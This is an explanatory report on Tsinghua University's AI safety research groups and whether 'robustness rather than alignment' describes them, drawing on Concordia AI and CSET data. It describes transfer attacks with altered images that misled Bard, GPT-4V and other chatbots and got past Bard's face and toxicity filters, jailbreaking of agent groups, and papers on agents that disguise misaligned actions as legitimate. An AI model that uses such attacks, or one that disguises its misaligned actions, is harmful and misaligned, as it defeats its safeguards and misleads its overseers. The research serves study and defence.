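Several sources credit "Tsinghua University" without naming a unit. CnAISDA's member list is one, and another is the member list of a working group on safety evaluations led by Shanghai AI Lab, where Tsinghua is one of 16 organisations. Tsinghua also took part in the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, which called for research on the risks of superintelligence. AI Safety in China attributes a 2026 security framework for the AI agent OpenClaw to Tsinghua and the company Ant Group.

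THUAI may have contributed to any of these. CoAI, for instance, would be a natural participant in a group on evaluating language models. Confirming this would require the names of the people involved. Even then, the name of someone like Huang Minlie would not confirm THUAI's involvement, because he has ties to both the institute and the computer science department.

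## Whether "robustness rather than alignment" describes the work

An early version of this description covered China as a whole. In a February 2022 talk, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said that many Chinese AI safety researchers worked on areas such as robustness and interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) instead of "more alignment-relevant topics like goal specification" (the problem of telling an AI system what it should aim for).

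Ng made the remark to qualify a more hopeful point, that interest in AI safety was growing in China. In 2021, for instance, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, who both sat on a committee that advises on national AI policy, had published an article with colleagues on the risks of human-level AI. The article summarised approaches to alignment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Ng gave no count of papers and did not single out Tsinghua.

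Concordia AI's first report, in October 2023, described Chinese research on robustness as internationally notable. On specification, it found that Chinese labs mostly used variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. Some labs had also built safety tests for Chinese language models, though not for dangerous capabilities.

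This criticism is milder than Ng's. In 2022 the complaint was that many researchers did not work on goal specification, and by 2023 it was that their work on it used a narrow set of methods.

### Robustness research before ChatGPT

In the month of Ng's talk, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, published figures that help to test the claim. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched a map of scientific papers, grouped by their citations of one another, for terms such as "adversarial example" and "human feedback". They read samples of the papers they found and kept eight clusters with 15,197 papers in all. Three clusters were mainly about robustness, two about interpretability and three about reward learning, in which a system learns its objective from people instead of being given it as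 a formula. Reward learning is the closest of the three areas to Ng's "goal specification".

| Area | Papers in the clusters | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | Rapid growth from 2018 to 2020, but clearly fewer papers than the United States |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | Much further behind the United States than in robustness |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | Third, after the United States and the European Union, with strong growth from 2015 to 2019 |

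These results support Ng on robustness but not on interpretability, where Toner and Acharya found Chinese researchers much less active. Both accounts could be right, since Ng compared topics within Chinese safety research while Toner and Acharya compared countries. Interpretability could have made up a large share of a small Chinese field even if Chinese work on it lagged far behind American output.

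China's third place in reward learning is only weak evidence against Ng. Most papers in the largest reward-learning cluster are about robots that learn by watching people perform a task. Toner and Acharya suspected that much of the work in these clusters had little to do with specifying goals. They were also unsure which papers to count, and put the share of relevant papers in one cluster at 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix.

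Toner and Acharya's figures for robustness are firmer. Their largest robustness cluster contains 4,406 papers, 72% of all the robustness papers they found, and is almost entirely about adversarial examples, the doctored inputs that TSAIL became known for working on. TSAIL had therefore specialised in the most popular robustness topic in the world, on which Americans published more than Chinese researchers did. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have drawn attention away from related problems. If so, this happened everywhere, and a preference for robustness was not peculiar to China.

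### Alignment becomes the largest category

By May 2024, alignment was the most common research direction in Concordia AI's national dataset. *The State of AI Safety in China* defines alignment as controlling the propensities of AI systems and making their actions beneficial to society. The alignment papers it features include work at Peking University on using a weaker model to correct a stronger one, and a study at Tianjin University of whether developers can control a model's values across languages. It also features several papers on "unlearning", or making a trained model forget something, such as dangerous knowledge.

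Only one of these alignment examples comes from Tsinghua, from its Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Researchers there argued that developers should align AI agents with what people intend, how the agent's environment behaves, and the agent's own limits of money and time. Zhou, Ng and Tse put both of the TSAIL papers they featured under robustness, so the 2024 report fits the usual description of the group.

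Alignment leads partly because Concordia AI excluded smaller models, whereas Ng's 2022 remark covered a field in which attacks on image classifiers were prominent. The rise of alignment between the two dates therefore reflects both a real change in research and a change in what Concordia AI counted.

The real change was probably still large. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 drew researchers towards language models, which need some kind of alignment training before the public can use them. At the end of 2024, Concordia AI found that Chinese work was still concentrated on alignment and robustness. The methods had become more varied, with new research on unlearning and on preventing people from retraining a model for harmful purposes. Interpretability's share had grown but was still small.

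More recent Chinese research includes problems that few readers would expect from Ng's description. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, reports a wave of papers on AI agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety or disguise misaligned actions as legitimate ones. These failures come from the agents' aims and tendencies and can occur without an attacker, so "robustness rather than alignment" is out of date as a description of Chinese safety research in general.

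### What counts as alignment

Whether the description fits a particular Tsinghua group depends partly on how broadly one defines alignment. Under Concordia AI's definition, training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is alignment, because it changes what the model tends to do. Some researchers would object that this doesn't address the hard problems of how to give a system the right goals when nobody can write them down, or how to supervise a system whose work is too difficult for people to judge. In refusal training, the developer has already decided which requests are harmful, and people can easily check whether the model refused.

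*technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a list of research areas posted online, supports this objection only in part. It puts RLHF under "value learning & specification", which would make refusal training that uses RLHF a form of goal specification, if a simple one. Concordia AI's first report also treated RLHF as specification research. But the list has a separate heading for scalable oversight, which covers ways of supervising AI systems when people cannot evaluate the output directly, such as having two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Refusal training contributes little to this kind of supervision. In May 2024 Zhou, Ng and Tse found only "preliminary attempts" at scalable oversight in China.

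The objection is therefore stronger for oversight than for specification. It also applies outside China, because companies everywhere use RLHF and similar methods to make their chatbots refuse harmful requests. Anyone who doesn't count such work as alignment at Tsinghua shouldn't count it as alignment at those companies either.

Another objection is that the word "rather" can suggest that robustness is a lesser substitute for safety research. Toner and Acharya instead found robustness to be the clearest and most cohesive of their three areas, and reward learning to be the most awkward fit with the idea of AI safety.

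This objection rebuts the claim that robustness researchers don't work on safety, but not Ng's narrower point. A country could have excellent research on attacks and defences and still have few people studying what goals advanced systems should have.

### TSAIL

The description fits TSAIL well up to about 2022. Its best-known safety research was on adversarial examples, and the systems it attacked were mostly image classifiers.

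TSAIL then applied the same expertise to chatbots. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether slightly altered pictures could mislead commercial systems that accept images. Dong Yinpeng is the first author and Zhu Jun the last. The team could not see inside Bard, so they altered the pictures using other models they had full access to, then asked Bard to describe them. An attack counted as successful if the description was wrong.

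The attacks succeeded 22% of the time against Bard, 26% against Microsoft's Bing Chat, 45% against OpenAI's GPT-4V and 86% against Baidu's ERNIE Bot. The team had not tailored the pictures to any of these systems, so the results suggested that models from different companies shared some weaknesses. The attacks also got past Bard's filters for faces and toxic images. All four products have since been replaced or heavily revised, so the figures don't show how vulnerable current models are.

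This is clearly robustness research, because Bard's task was to describe the picture and it made a mistake. The other TSAIL paper in Concordia AI's 2024 report, on attacking groups of AI agents, is closer to alignment research. Its subject was "jailbreaking", or getting a system to do things that its training or instructions should prevent, so it also tested how well alignment training holds up.

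By 2025 the group was also working on that training. Zhang, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *STAIR* that models that learn to refuse harmful requests immediately tend to become less useful and can still comply with ones that look harmless. *STAIR* trains a model to think about the risks of a request before answering.

The training has three stages. First, the researchers teach the model to reason in distinct steps. Second, they have it explore many lines of reasoning for each request and score the results for safety and helpfulness, so that a safe answer always scores higher than an unsafe one, however helpful the unsafe one is. The model learns which steps to prefer by comparing better and worse ones, and the researchers repeat the process with the improved model. Third, they train another model to judge reasoning steps, which can help the first model search for a better answer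 during use.

Models trained this way produced fewer harmful answers and lost less of their helpfulness than models trained to refuse outright. With the extra search, they resisted common jailbreaks about as well as Claude 3.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models.

*STAIR* is alignment research under Concordia AI's definition because it changes a model's tendencies through training. It also involves a little goal specification, since it uses a rule that ranks safety above helpfulness. But the researchers wrote that rule themselves rather than having the model work out what people value. Much of the motivation was still resistance to attack, which is TSAIL's old concern.

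Zhu and Dong co-wrote both the Bard study and *STAIR*, so the same people took up a new kind of work. *STAIR* appeared in February 2025, the month Dong moved to the College of AI, so it is harder to credit to THUAI alone.

"Robustness rather than alignment" was an accurate description of TSAIL's work before 2023 and a broadly accurate one in 2023 and 2024. From 2025, "robustness and safety alignment" is a better description. Two or three papers are too few to show how the group divides its time, and robustness may well still be the larger part of its work.

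### CoAI

The phrase "robustness rather than alignment" has always described CoAI, Huang Minlie's group, less well. The group came to AI safety from research on conversation, where the obvious problem is a chatbot that says something harmful to an ordinary user, which can happen without any attack.

Much of the group's safety research has been on evaluation. Zhang, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *SafetyBench*, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English covering seven areas, including mental health, illegal activities, privacy and bias. The team tested 25 models and found GPT-4 well ahead of the others. The paper's last two authors are Huang and Tang Jie, who directs the Foundation Model Research Center.

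Multiple-choice questions test whether a model recognises the safe option, not whether it behaves safely. *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark from the group, tests behaviour more directly by giving AI agents 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. None of the 16 agents tested scored above 60% for safety. The researchers attributed the low scores to two general defects, a lack of robustness and poor awareness of risk. Poor awareness of risk is closer to an alignment problem, because an agent can harm its user simply by carrying out an instruction without considering the consequences.

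Concordia AI would place work of this kind under "monitoring", a category separate from both robustness and alignment. The phrase "robustness rather than alignment" therefore leaves out the work CoAI was best known for.

The group has also worked on training. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models?* (2025), Huang and colleagues studied models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Better reasoning had not reliably made these models safer. The team first collected safe answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and trained other models to imitate them, but this helped very little. They then identified three recurring faults in the reasoning behind those answers. Correcting for these faults in the training data improved safety substantially.

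They also found that short reasoning, or even reasoning that followed a fixed template, worked about as well as long reasoning and was easier for the models to learn. This is in slight tension with *STAIR*, which searches extensively for good chains of reasoning. The two papers used different models and training methods, so neither refutes the other. But they show that two Tsinghua groups were working in 2025 on the same alignment question of how much a model should think about safety before it answers.

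CoAI is therefore best described as having worked on evaluation in 2023 and 2024, and on both evaluation and safety training since. Someone who reserves "alignment" for scalable oversight could still say that none of these papers qualifies, but that narrower definition gives no more reason to call them robustness research.

### THUNLP

The papers featured in Concordia AI's 2024 report do not show what kind of safety research THUNLP did. One of the group's best-known projects from the period, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), is alignment work. It is a large collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 rated for qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Developers can use the ratings in place of human judgments when they train a model to give better answers. Sun Maosong, who holds a post at THUAI, is the paper's last author.

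*UltraFeedback* has little to do with attacks, so "robustness" would be the wrong label for it. But it was mainly meant to make open models more useful, and some surveyors would not count it as safety research.
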